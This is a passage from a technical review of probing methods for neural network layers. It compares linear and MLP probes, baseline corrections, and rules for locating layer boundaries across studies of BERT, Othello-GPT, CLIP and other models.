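In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) compared several baselines on 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They probed for properties such as a word's last letter, using a floor that depends only on the word's length and which letters it contains. When they probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question, the embedding already gave about 70 percent of the score above the floor.

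They also probed the last token of a prompt that asked for the property. The curve there has a bump at about a tenth of the network's depth, similar in every model, and a second rise in the upper half, larger in bigger models. All 16 models seem to have the last letter available at that position when the baseline is the word-only floor, but five never rise above the score from the word's own tokens. Acharya and colleagues don't claim to know whether the late rise in the bigger models reflects new computation or only a format that a linear probe reads more easily.

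### Which corrections can move a peak

The following invented example applies all four corrections to one tagging curve. The floor is 95 percent and the ceiling is 100.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained network | 90 | 94 | **97** | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| Accuracy, untrained network | 90 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Accuracy, layer joined with layer 0 | 90 | 94 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
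| Trained minus untrained | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | **8** |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | **8** | 7 |
| Gain over previous layer (LBP) | – | **4** | 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Share of headroom (U) | −1.0 | −0.2 | **0.4** | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The peak stays at layer 2 only with the fixed floor and ceiling. Between any two layers i and j,

Uᵢ − Uⱼ = (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ) / (ceiling − floor)

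so every difference keeps its sign and grows by the same factor. Subtracting layer 0's score from every layer also leaves the peak in place, which is why GBP and raw accuracy always peak together. A fixed floor can still make a curve look steeper. With a floor of 0.61 and a ceiling of 1, every rise looks about 2.6 times as large.

An untrained network's score varies by layer, so subtracting it moves the peak to another layer if that layer's untrained score falls short of the peak layer's by more than its trained score does. Conditional probing adds back the baseline information each layer has dropped. For part of speech in RoBERTa, this amount grows from about 0.01 bits at layer 4 to 0.045 at layer 12, so conditional probing raises the scores of deep layers more and tends to move peaks later. Measuring each layer's gain over the previous one usually moves peaks earlier, because most curves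 climb steeply at first and then flatten.

The corrections can also be combined. Garg defines a version of U in which the probe gets the simple inputs along with the layer. This version can move the peak even though its floor and ceiling are fixed, because some layers have dropped more of the simple inputs than others.

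## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on transformer language models

Few papers publish linear and MLP curves for the same layers, so nobody knows how often the two differ. In the comparisons that exist, whether they differ depends mainly on the property being probed. The curves nearly coincide for the grammatical form of a word but differ greatly for the position on a game board. In some cases, they differ because the MLP probe performs worse than the linear one.

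### Inflection and lexemes in 25 models

In the largest comparison, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 transformers, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. They predicted each word's lexeme and inflection. The lexeme is the word's dictionary entry, which "walk" and "walked" share. The inflection is its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, which "walked" and "jumped" share. Their linear probe is a ridge regression, whose best weights can be computed exactly with a formula. Their MLP has one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and is trained by gradient descent.

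In English, linear probes identify inflection with about 90 to 98 percent accuracy at every depth. Across 19 English models with results at five depths each, the MLP's accuracy is within 2.5 points of the linear probe's in 91 of 95 cases. Li and Subramani also cite a 2025 study by Dang and colleagues in which linear classifiers matched MLPs on word structure in two multilingual models.

In one of the four exceptions, English inflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP scores 66.6 percent on the embeddings and the linear probe 91.3. A quarter of the way up the model, both score about 96 percent. Anyone who ran only the MLP would wrongly conclude that inflection emerges in the early layers, when the linear probe can already read it from the embeddings. The MLP's shortfall must come from how it trained, because its 64 hidden units are more than enough to reproduce the linear probe. With eight inflection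 labels, the linear probe computes eight weighted sums, and any weighted sum z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so 16 hidden units could compute all eight.

Selectivity for inflection is 40 to 60 points through most of the network, but it can be far lower at the embedding layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rises from 4 to 52 points over the first quarter of the layers, while accuracy on the real labels rises only from 91 to 97 percent. Most of the increase in selectivity comes from control accuracy, which falls from 87 to 46 percent as words become harder to recognise.

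The two probes' results differ much more for lexemes. In English, linear accuracy starts between 83 and 98 percent and ends lower in every model. According to the paper's text, the fall is steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, but in its tables linear accuracy at the last layer of the Turkish models is still 61 to 80 percent, and only the MLP drops as low as 23 to 44 percent.

Each cell below gives English lexeme accuracy with the linear probe, then with the MLP. The last row gives the MLP's average lead in points, calculated from the figures for all 19 models.

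| Model | Embedding | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 85.8 / 90.6 | 77.3 / 88.8 | 66.5 / 80.8 | 56.4 / 71.9 | 50.7 / 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.5 / 79.2 | 79.9 / 95.9 | 61.0 / 90.1 | 65.4 / 88.6 | 59.9 / 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 / 86.3 | 79.4 / 80.8 | 79.6 / 85.7 | 81.6 / 84.0 | 74.9 / 56.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 / 97.6 | 92.8 / 89.1 | 86.5 / 82.3 | 82.9 / 68.3 | 77.2 / 65.5 |
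| MLP's lead, 19 models | −0.1 | +5.0 | +9.7 | +6.2 | −9.2 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear curve falls 19 points between one quarter and one half of the network's depth, while the MLP curve falls 6. Someone using the linear probe to find the layer where the model discards word identity would place it in this range. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP curve falls 27 points in the last quarter of the network, while the linear curve falls 7.

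The collapse probably has more to do with the MLP than with Llama. At the last layer the MLP is worse than the linear probe in 13 of the 19 models, and in GPT-2 Small it scores 7.5 percent against the linear probe's 53.0. The MLP is also the smaller probe for this task. The English data contain 7,848 lexemes. If each is a class, a linear probe on Llama's 4,096 coordinates has about 32 million weights, while the MLP has about 760,000 because its hidden layer has only 64 units. Switching from the linear probe to the MLP therefore adds nonlinearity, which increases capacity, but also narrows the probe, which reduces it.

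### The linear separability gap

To compare the probes while allowing for memorising, Li and Subramani define the linear separability gap, which is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's:

gap = S_MLP − S_linear

On average it is negative for both lexemes and inflection, in early, middle and late layers. They conclude that the MLP uses its extra capacity to fit spurious correlations rather than linguistic structure.

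Written in terms of accuracy A and control accuracy C, the gap is

(A_MLP − A_linear) − (C_MLP − C_linear)

so it is negative whenever the MLP gains more on the random labels than on the real ones, however much it gains on the real ones. For inflection in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, their interpretation fits. The MLP gains 0.3 points on the real labels and 7.1 on the random ones, which makes the gap −6.8. The extra capacity has bought almost nothing except memory.

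A positive gap is harder to interpret. Turkish is the main exception to the negative gaps, and Li and Subramani take it as a case where an MLP can extract selective information that a linear probe misses. But in every Turkish model, at every depth in the tables, the MLP is less accurate on lexemes than the linear probe. On the embeddings of the Turkish-only model, the linear probe reaches 97.8 percent accuracy on the real labels and 98.0 on the random control labels, while the MLP reaches 60.1 and 42.6. The gap is +17.7 points because the MLP falls further behind the linear probe on the random labels than on the real ones. Turkish has the smallest dataset of the six languages, 20,881 words, so the MLP may have had too few examples.

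The mostly negative gap is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's conclusions, that lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. If it did, the MLP's advantage should grow in the deeper layers. Its average lead in accuracy does grow from nothing to 9.7 points over the first half of the network, but then shrinks and becomes a deficit. The deficit can't show that the encoding has become linear again, because a better MLP might have kept its lead, so the evidence for the upper layers is inconclusive.

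But the negative gap isn't good evidence against the conclusion either. In the middle of BERT Base, the MLP beats the linear probe by 14.3 points on lexemes and by 20.8 on random labels, for a gap of −6.5. Predicting the random labels depends on recognising word forms, and the MLP does this better despite having less than a tenth as many weights to store labels in. Its higher accuracy on random labels counts against it when the gap is calculated, but it also suggests that BERT's middle layers encode word forms partly in a way that linear probes miss, which is close to what Li and Subramani claim.

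### What lexeme selectivity measures

Li and Subramani describe selectivity for lexemes as close to zero throughout, and infer that high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. The design of the control task creates a problem for this inference.

If every lexeme had exactly one form, the real task and the control task would both require the probe to map each word form to a fixed label. Recognising the form would be necessary and sufficient for both. Selectivity would therefore be about zero on every layer, however well the layer identified words, and its curve would carry no information about the network.

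When lexemes have several forms, the lexeme task differs from the control task. A probe that has learned the label for "walk" may also get "walked" right if the two vectors are similar, but that similarity doesn't help it predict random labels. Lexeme selectivity therefore measures how far a layer groups the forms of a word together, not how well it identifies the word, which is what researchers usually take lexeme accuracy to show.

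The published figures allow a rough check because the languages differ in how many forms a lexeme has. The table gives the ratio of distinct forms to lexemes in each dataset, and the range of linear selectivity across models for layers from a quarter of the way up to the last.

| Language | Forms per lexeme | Linear lexeme selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | about 0 |
| German | 1.3 | 1 to 11 |
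| English | 1.5 | 5 to 18 |
| French | 1.8 | 3 to 15 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 9 to 22 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | −4 to 14 |

Chinese has almost exactly one form per lexeme, and its selectivity is within a third of a point of zero in every model, even where lexeme accuracy is 98 percent. Russian has nearly three forms per lexeme and the highest selectivity. Turkish has the most forms, yet its selectivity is close to zero in all four Qwen models tested on it, so the number of forms can't be the only influence. Li and Subramani also caution that lexeme prediction has far more classes than inflection prediction and that rare words cause many of the errors, so some of the contrast between the tasks may reflect a difference in difficulty.

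The same argument helps explain their results on training. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lexeme accuracy is highest at early checkpoints and tends to fall during training, while lexeme selectivity rises. Both trends could occur if training makes individual forms harder to tell apart but brings related forms closer together. A more direct test would be to train the probe on some forms of each lexeme and test it on the others.

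### The Othello board

For some properties, a linear probe and an MLP produce very different curves. The best-known case is a small transformer trained on Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The model in *Emergent World Representations* has 8 layers and was trained on the move lists of 20 million random games, without any input showing the board. It predicts an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries.

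The probes predict whether each square is black, white or empty. These are their error rates in percent:

| Layer | Linear | MLP | Linear, untrained network | MLP, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
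| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 28.9 | 26.4 |

The linear curve is nearly flat, changing by less than 3 points across the whole network, while the MLP's error falls by a factor of more than six between layers 1 and 7. Usually the stronger probe has the flatter curve. The MLP does little better than the linear probe on the untrained network, so it can't be computing the board itself from whatever record of the moves remains there. *Emergent World Representations* concludes that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

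Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe and changed the labels. The model has to predict moves for both players in turn, which depends on whose disc is on a square rather than on its colour. So they labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A linear probe reaches 99.6 percent accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75 percent with black and white labels.

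The linear probe fails on black and white for the same reason it fails on XOR. A disc that is "mine" is black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. If r is 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and t is 1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones, the colour is the product r × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read r and t separately but can't multiply them, whereas an MLP can.

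The ease of detecting empty squares also explains why the linear curve is flat at that height. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe tells empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 percent accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9 percent just after it. On average about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 75 percent. After the first layer, the linear probe has little more to gain from detecting empty squares.

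With the relative labels, the linear curve rises much as the MLP's did with the colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies of 90.8, 94.8, 97.1, 98.3, 99.1, 99.5, 99.5 and 99.5 percent over eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues have almost the same series. (In their table the series starts in the column for the embedding. The embedding holds only the latest move and its place in the sequence, which isn't enough to know 91 percent of the board, so this row probably starts one layer later than the rows for the other probes. An offset like that would move any boundary read from the table by a layer.)

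A causal test also supports the relative labels. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the model's vectors to flip a disc. The model's list of legal moves then had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. The average was 0.12 with the older method, which adjusts the vectors step by step using the MLP probe, and 2.72 with no intervention.

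An accurate probe can be used to test whether the model works out the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probe gets all 64 squares right with the first layer where the model's own output step gives the right moves. From about move 30, midway through the game, the moves are sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. They suggest that the model has a simpler way to find the legal moves when few squares are empty.

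Garg re-examined the same model in 2026 using a floor computed from the moves alone. This floor assigns each disc to the player who placed it, ignoring flips, and is correct on about 80 percent of squares. The linear probe for black and white scores 74 percent, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. The MLP scores 89 percent, which closes 45 percent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. With the relative labels, the floor is 81 percent and a linear probe scores 99 percent.

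The floor of 80 percent comes from boosted decision trees, though, which are a better decoder than a linear probe. A linear readout of the same features gets 76 percent, so the linear probe is 2 points below the floor rather than 6 when the decoders match. Garg also trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used, so 89 percent is a low estimate for the MLP. These scores come from one selected layer per set of labels. In the original curves, the linear probe reaches 79.6 percent at its best layer, just below the 80 percent floor, and the MLP gets 88.7 percent at its worst, well above it. The linear curve is flat and doesn't show more than a record of who played where at any layer, so it has no stages to interpret.

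### Other comparisons layer by layer

The linear and nonlinear probe curves for Othello diverge because the label is a nonlinear combination of quantities that the network represents linearly. When those quantities are present from the start, the same condition can flatten the nonlinear probe's curve. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* probes the transformer PatchTST for properties of its input, such as volatility. MLP probes score 91 to 99 percent on the embedding, and neither attention nor the feed-forward block changes that by more than 1.4 points. Linear probe scores do rise at the feed-forward block, and the rise reflects a real computation. The paper concludes that this block puts information that was already there into a form that a linear output step can read.

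Probe results can also differ between two properties in the same network. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. (This is Shubh Garg, not the Pranjal Garg of the Othello floor.) They trained probes to name a colour or a spatial relation, such as "on" or "beneath", from the vector at the end of a caption. They then changed the colour or relation word and measured how often the probe gave the new answer. The scores below are that rate minus the chance rate.

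| Layer | Colour, linear | Colour, MLP | Relation, linear | Relation, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

For colour, both probes' curves rise most between layers 10 and 11. For spatial relations, the linear curve has a low hump around layers 4 to 6, while the MLP curve peaks at layer 2 and then declines. The linear curve suggests that CLIP builds up relations towards the middle of the network, whereas the MLP curve suggests that they are easiest to find near the input and fade afterwards. By layer 10 the MLP no longer outperforms the linear probe, which Garg and Shani take as evidence that the relation is missing from the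 final vector rather than encoded nonlinearly in it.

The linear probe sometimes beats the MLP in this study too. On plain word counts, which include the changed word itself, the linear probe scores 0.36 for relations and the MLP 0.22. The training set for relations has only about 1,200 captions, and the MLP has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. At layer 2 the MLP scores almost exactly the same as it does on word counts, so its early peak may reflect little more than how easily the caption's words can still be identified there.

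In another study, changing the probe did not change the shape of the curve. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models a text in which someone turns left or right several times by multiples of 90 degrees, and asked what the person would see at the end. Linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99 percent accuracy at most layers, since the text states them. The model has to work out which direction the person ends up facing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, probe accuracy for this final direction rises over layers 1 to 20 and falls over layers 21 to 28.

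In preliminary runs by Yang and colleagues, MLP probes were more accurate than linear probes, but their accuracy rose and fell in the same layers. Yang and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Ju and colleagues found the same kind of agreement. The matching fall is informative because a fall in linear-probe accuracy alone could mean that the information had only changed form. The matching rise is informative too. Adding up turns is a nonlinear problem, since four right turns of 90 degrees cancel out, so an MLP with access to all the turns might have solved it at an early layer. That it didn't suggests either that the turns weren't all available at that token or that the probe couldn't learn to combine them. However, Yang and colleagues give no MLP scores, so a shift of a layer or two in the peak could have gone unnoticed.

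A gap between the linear and MLP curves is evidence of nonlinear encoding only at layers where the MLP scores higher, and preferably where it has no such advantage on an untrained network. Where the MLP scores lower, the cause is its width, how it was trained or how many examples it had. A wide enough MLP can represent any linear probe, so a simple safeguard is to start its training from the linear solution and treat a held-out score that is still lower at any layer as a sign of overfitting.

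## How the layer of a boundary is computed, and how the probe moves it

A probing curve has a score for every layer, but papers usually report a boundary as a single layer. Researchers use several rules to choose that layer from the curve. Different rules can give different layers for the same curve, and changing the probe affects the results of some rules much more than others.

### Five rules and an invented network

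The simplest rule takes the peak, the layer with the highest score. Another takes the first layer that reaches a threshold, such as 85 percent, and a third looks for the largest jump from one layer to the next. The remaining two rules average the layer numbers. The expected layer weights each layer by its gain over the layer before:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × gain(ℓ) / Σ gain(ℓ)

where ℓ runs from 1 to the last layer, L. The centre of gravity uses the weights that one probe learns when it reads a mixture of all the layers:

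centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

where ℓ runs from 0 to L and the weights s(ℓ) sum to one.

Suppose a linear probe and an MLP read the same network, which has five layers above the embedding.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy | 60 | 70 | 82 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| Linear gain | – | 10 | 12 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| MLP accuracy | 86 | 89 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 90 |
| MLP gain | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

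The rules give these layers:

| Rule | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4 | 3 and 4 (tied) |
| First layer at 85 percent or above | 3 | 0 |
| First layer at least halfway from the curve's lowest to its highest score | 2 | 1 |
| Largest jump | into 2 | into 1 |
| Expected layer | 1.68 | 0 |
| Expected layer, counting losses as zero | 2.00 | 1.67 |

The linear curve alone gives layers from 1.68 to 4, depending on how the layer is computed. The centre of gravity is not included because it requires a probe trained on all the layers together. Using the accuracies as weights would be a poor substitute, because it gives 2.72 for the linear probe and 2.53 for the MLP, both close to the 2.5 that a flat curve would give.

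In this example, the boundary set by the fixed threshold moves the most when the probe changes. A probe that scores higher at every layer reaches any threshold at the same layer or an earlier one, so it can only move this boundary towards the input. The boundary also depends on the level of the threshold. At 91 percent, it is layer 4 for the linear probe and layer 2 for the MLP, and at 92 percent the linear probe has no boundary.

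The halfway rule adjusts to each curve and places the two probes' boundaries within a layer of each other. But it also gives a nearly flat curve a boundary that looks as definite as any other. The largest-jump rule has the same problem, since it marks a boundary for both probes even though the largest jump is 12 points for the linear probe and only 3 for the MLP.

The peak depends on small differences near the top of the curve. With the linear probe, layer 4 scores one point higher than layer 3. Changing the random seed can reverse a difference smaller than one point, as it did for ELMo's two contextual layers.

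Some curves also have two peaks. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a LessWrong post, used support vector machines (another kind of classifier) to predict from a model's vectors for a short text, such as "An apple", whether the object is edible. In 80-layer Llama and Qwen models, the curves peak around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. If a different probe did slightly better at the smaller peak, the reported layer could move by nine or more.

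### What moves the expected layer

The MLP's expected layer is 0, even though the formula averages the numbers 1 to 5, because the MLP's score drops at layer 5. The gains at layers 1 to 3 contribute 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 10 to the numerator, and the loss at layer 5 contributes −2 × 5 = −10. An average with negative weights can lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged. A score of 91 at layer 5 would give an expected layer of 1.0, and a score of 89 would give −1.67.

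Rearranging the sum makes the dependence on the probe easier to see:

expected layer = Σ [score(L) − score(ℓ)] / [score(L) − score(0)]

Here ℓ runs from 0 to L − 1. The numerator is the sum of how far each layer falls short of the final layer, and the denominator is the total rise. For the linear probe, the shortfalls are 28, 18, 6, −2 and −3, which add up to 47, and 47 / 28 is 1.68.

A stronger probe that halves every shortfall therefore leaves the expected layer unchanged, but one that helps mainly at layer 0 moves it later. If the linear probe's score at layer 0 rose from 60 to 68 and nothing else changed, the expected layer would rise from 1.68 to 1.95, even though the probe could now extract more from the input. With a threshold, the same improvement could move the boundary earlier but not later.

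The last layer's score appears in every term, so a one-point error in it changes the numerator by L points. This error matters most when the total rise is small.

### The BERT pipeline study

Tenney and colleagues, in the study behind the pipeline claim, introduced the expected layer and the centre of gravity as summaries of BERT's layers. They used edge probing, which puts different tasks into one format. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text, called spans, and predicts a label. In part-of-speech tagging the span is a single word, while in coreference the probe receives two spans and predicts whether they refer to the same thing. The probe condenses each span into one vector with a trained attention step and passes the result to an MLP. It receives nothing from outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from BERT.

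The first measurement uses one probe per task, trained on a mixture of all the layers:

h = γ Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is a token's vector at layer ℓ and γ is a trained scale. The weights s(ℓ) come from a softmax, and training adjusts them along with the probe. Their centre of gravity is meant to show which layers the probe finds most useful.

The second measurement, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain at layer ℓ is

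gain(ℓ) = score(0 to ℓ) − score(0 to ℓ − 1)

and these gains go into the formula for the expected layer. Each probe has access to everything the one before it had, so in principle the scores should never fall.

These results are for BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. Constituents are phrases, and semantic roles describe who did what to whom. Proto-roles are finer properties, such as whether a participant was aware of what was happening. Relations connect two nouns, for example as cause and effect.

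| Task | F1, layer 0 | F1, all layers | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.5 | 96.7 | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 73.6 | 87.0 | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 85.6 | 95.5 | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Named entities | 90.6 | 96.1 | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 81.3 | 91.4 | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 80.5 | 91.9 | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 77.7 | 83.7 | 9.93 | 12.72 |
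| Relations | 60.7 | 84.2 | 9.40 | 12.83 |

Tenney and colleagues report a consistent order on both measures, with parts of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The expected layers fit this order, and so do the centres of gravity, except for a reversal of 0.12 layers between dependencies and semantic roles. The 12-layer BERT gave the same general order. The order can vary in individual sentences, where later layers often change the early classification of a word as they process more of the context.

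The two measures give different depths for the same task. For many tasks, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, is placed at layer 3 based on the gains and at layer 12 based on the mixing weights.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts. Once a little context is available, a probe can guess many examples from shallow statistics, and only the hard ones need later layers. They also observe that the largest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. On this reading, the expected layer mostly reflects the easy examples, and the centre of gravity reflects where the information is most complete. The number of easy examples depends on what the probe can learn from its training data, and all the published numbers come from one form of probe.

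The centre of gravity can also make a task with no preferred layer look like a task from the middle of the network, because a probe that weights all 25 layers equally has a centre of exactly 12. Tenney and colleagues found nearly uniform weights for proto-roles and relations, whose centres are 12.72 and 12.83, both lower than the centre for constituents.

The weights may also be poorly determined. In the two-layer XOR network from earlier, a linear probe can read the answer from any mixture that gives layer 1 some weight, because the probe can scale the third bit back up. Layer 1's final weight depends partly on the optimiser and on when training stops. Fayyaz and colleagues warn that the size of a layer's vectors can also affect its weight.

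### Testing the order statistically

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) correlate the centre of gravity and the expected layer with the tasks' pipeline order. The centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), so its agreement with the pipeline could easily be chance. The expected layer correlates very strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

Niu and colleagues found an explanation other than stages for the strong correlation. For each task, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the gains from a uniform distribution, which is zero when every layer contributes equally and large when a few layers contribute most of the gain. This divergence correlates with pipeline order almost as strongly (r = −0.869, p = 0.005). The tasks at the end of the pipeline have the most evenly distributed gains.

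A simple calculation shows how an even distribution can pass for a late stage. Suppose a task gets 80 percent of its total gain at layer 1 and the rest in equal parts from layers 2 to 24, whose average is 13. Its expected layer is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.4

A second task gets 30 percent at layer 1 and the rest in equal parts from the same layers. Its expected layer is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 13 = 9.4

These are almost exactly the values for parts of speech and relations in BERT-large, yet both invented tasks gain most at layer 1 and neither has a later stage of its own. The real gains are less regular, but Niu and colleagues report that they peak within the first four layers for all eight tasks and at layer 1 for six. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results on seven other BERT models are similar, with most of the gain in the first three layers.

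Changing the probe could therefore reorder the tasks even if the later layers stayed the same. If a stronger probe achieved half of the first task's layer-1 gain from the embedding alone, the task's expected layer would rise from 3.4 to 5.0.

Niu and colleagues also object to any averaging of layer numbers, arguing that the numbers are ordinal and so give the order of the layers but not the distances between them. This seems too strict, since an average is a reasonable summary if each layer counts as one step of computation. But the average can't distinguish a concentrated late gain from a long tail.

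As an alternative, they ranked each task's 24 gains from largest to smallest and compared the ranks with depth using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the gains shrink at every step and 0 if they have no relation to depth. τ ranges from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations, so gains tend to shrink with depth in every task, but less consistently in tasks later in the pipeline. τ also correlates with pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), though less strongly than the unevenness of the gains does.

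The cumulative scores also fall in places, which shouldn't happen if each probe makes full use of its layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a new layer can add distracting features that make the probe overfit. Niu and colleagues reply that the scores then mix what BERT contains with how well the probe generalises, and the two are hard to separate.

Even small errors of this kind could change the order of tasks whose expected layers are close. Tagging improves by only 8.2 points across all the layers of BERT-large, so if the top probe's score were 0.2 points higher, the expected layer for tagging would move from 3.39 to 3.88, past constituents at 3.79. The gap between the first five tasks and the last three is too wide for an error of that size to close.

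Niu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline claim is inconclusive at best. The same data fit an account in which surface, syntactic and semantic information runs through all the layers in parallel, with the semantic information more evenly dispersed. Their conclusion is fair as a judgement on the expected layer, but the pipeline order has some support from another method. Cao and colleagues found it for tagging, parsing and named entities by masking BERT's weights.

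### Jawahar's ten sentence tasks

The slogan that BERT keeps surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top comes from a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah. They probed each layer of the 12-layer BERT separately on ten tasks about whole sentences and read the stages off the peaks. Niu and colleagues list the peak layers:

| Type | Task | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
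| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word from a list appears | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Top-level phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Two neighbouring words swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 |
| Semantic | One word replaced by an odd one | 12 |
| Semantic | Two joined clauses swapped | 9 |

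Peak layer separates only the surface tasks from the rest. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9. Kendall's τ between the peak layer and the type of task is 0.596 for all ten tasks, but drops to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Niu and colleagues also assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy. With this assignment, τ is 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks.

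Some peaks mean very little because they rest on very small differences between layers. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differ by at most 0.3 points. When Niu and colleagues forced the tasks into separate layers, tense moved from layer 9 to layer 5.

The result also depends on which tasks are labelled semantic. A reviewer of the paper questioned whether tense and number are semantic, and Niu and colleagues agree that they are arguably matters of syntax or word form. If the three tense and number tasks are moved out of the semantic group, the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9 and the two remaining semantic tasks at layers 9 and 12. That looks more like the original claim, although two tasks are too few to establish it.

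### Layer weights for each sentence

Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights are the same for every sentence, while Niu and colleagues' probe, GridLoc, computes new weights for each one. For every layer, a small recurrent network sets how much attention each token gets. A second attention step then weights the layers, and an MLP makes the prediction. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data.

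The averages agree with the earlier reanalysis. With 600 sets of weights per task, τ between the most heavily weighted layer and the type of task falls from 0.503 to 0.134 when the surface tasks are excluded.

The variation around those averages is large. The standard deviation of the top layer across sentences ranges from about 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. For the task with swapped neighbouring words, it was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. In one run that Niu and colleagues show, the probe's average weights didn't settle until about the fifteenth pass, so stopping its training earlier would have given a different depth.

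The choice of token varied much less. In nearly every task, the probe attends to the same sensible token at all layers, such as the verb for tense. The exception is tree depth, where the probe attends to prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and to nouns at layer 7.3, so words at a single level of the traditional pipeline occupy different layers.

Niu and colleagues prefer attention weights to scores, partly because, they argue, training doesn't overfit the weights, which are not its objective. But the weights are still learned along with the rest of the probe, and the differences between seeds suggest that the weights are no more stable than accuracy as a guide to depth.

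### One peak for many kinds of word

A single layer number can also hide differences within a task. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed two 12-layer models on Dutch text: BERTje, trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on 104 languages. They used edge probing for tagging, dependency parsing, named entities and coreference, with one set of probes that read a single layer and another that read cumulative mixtures of layers.

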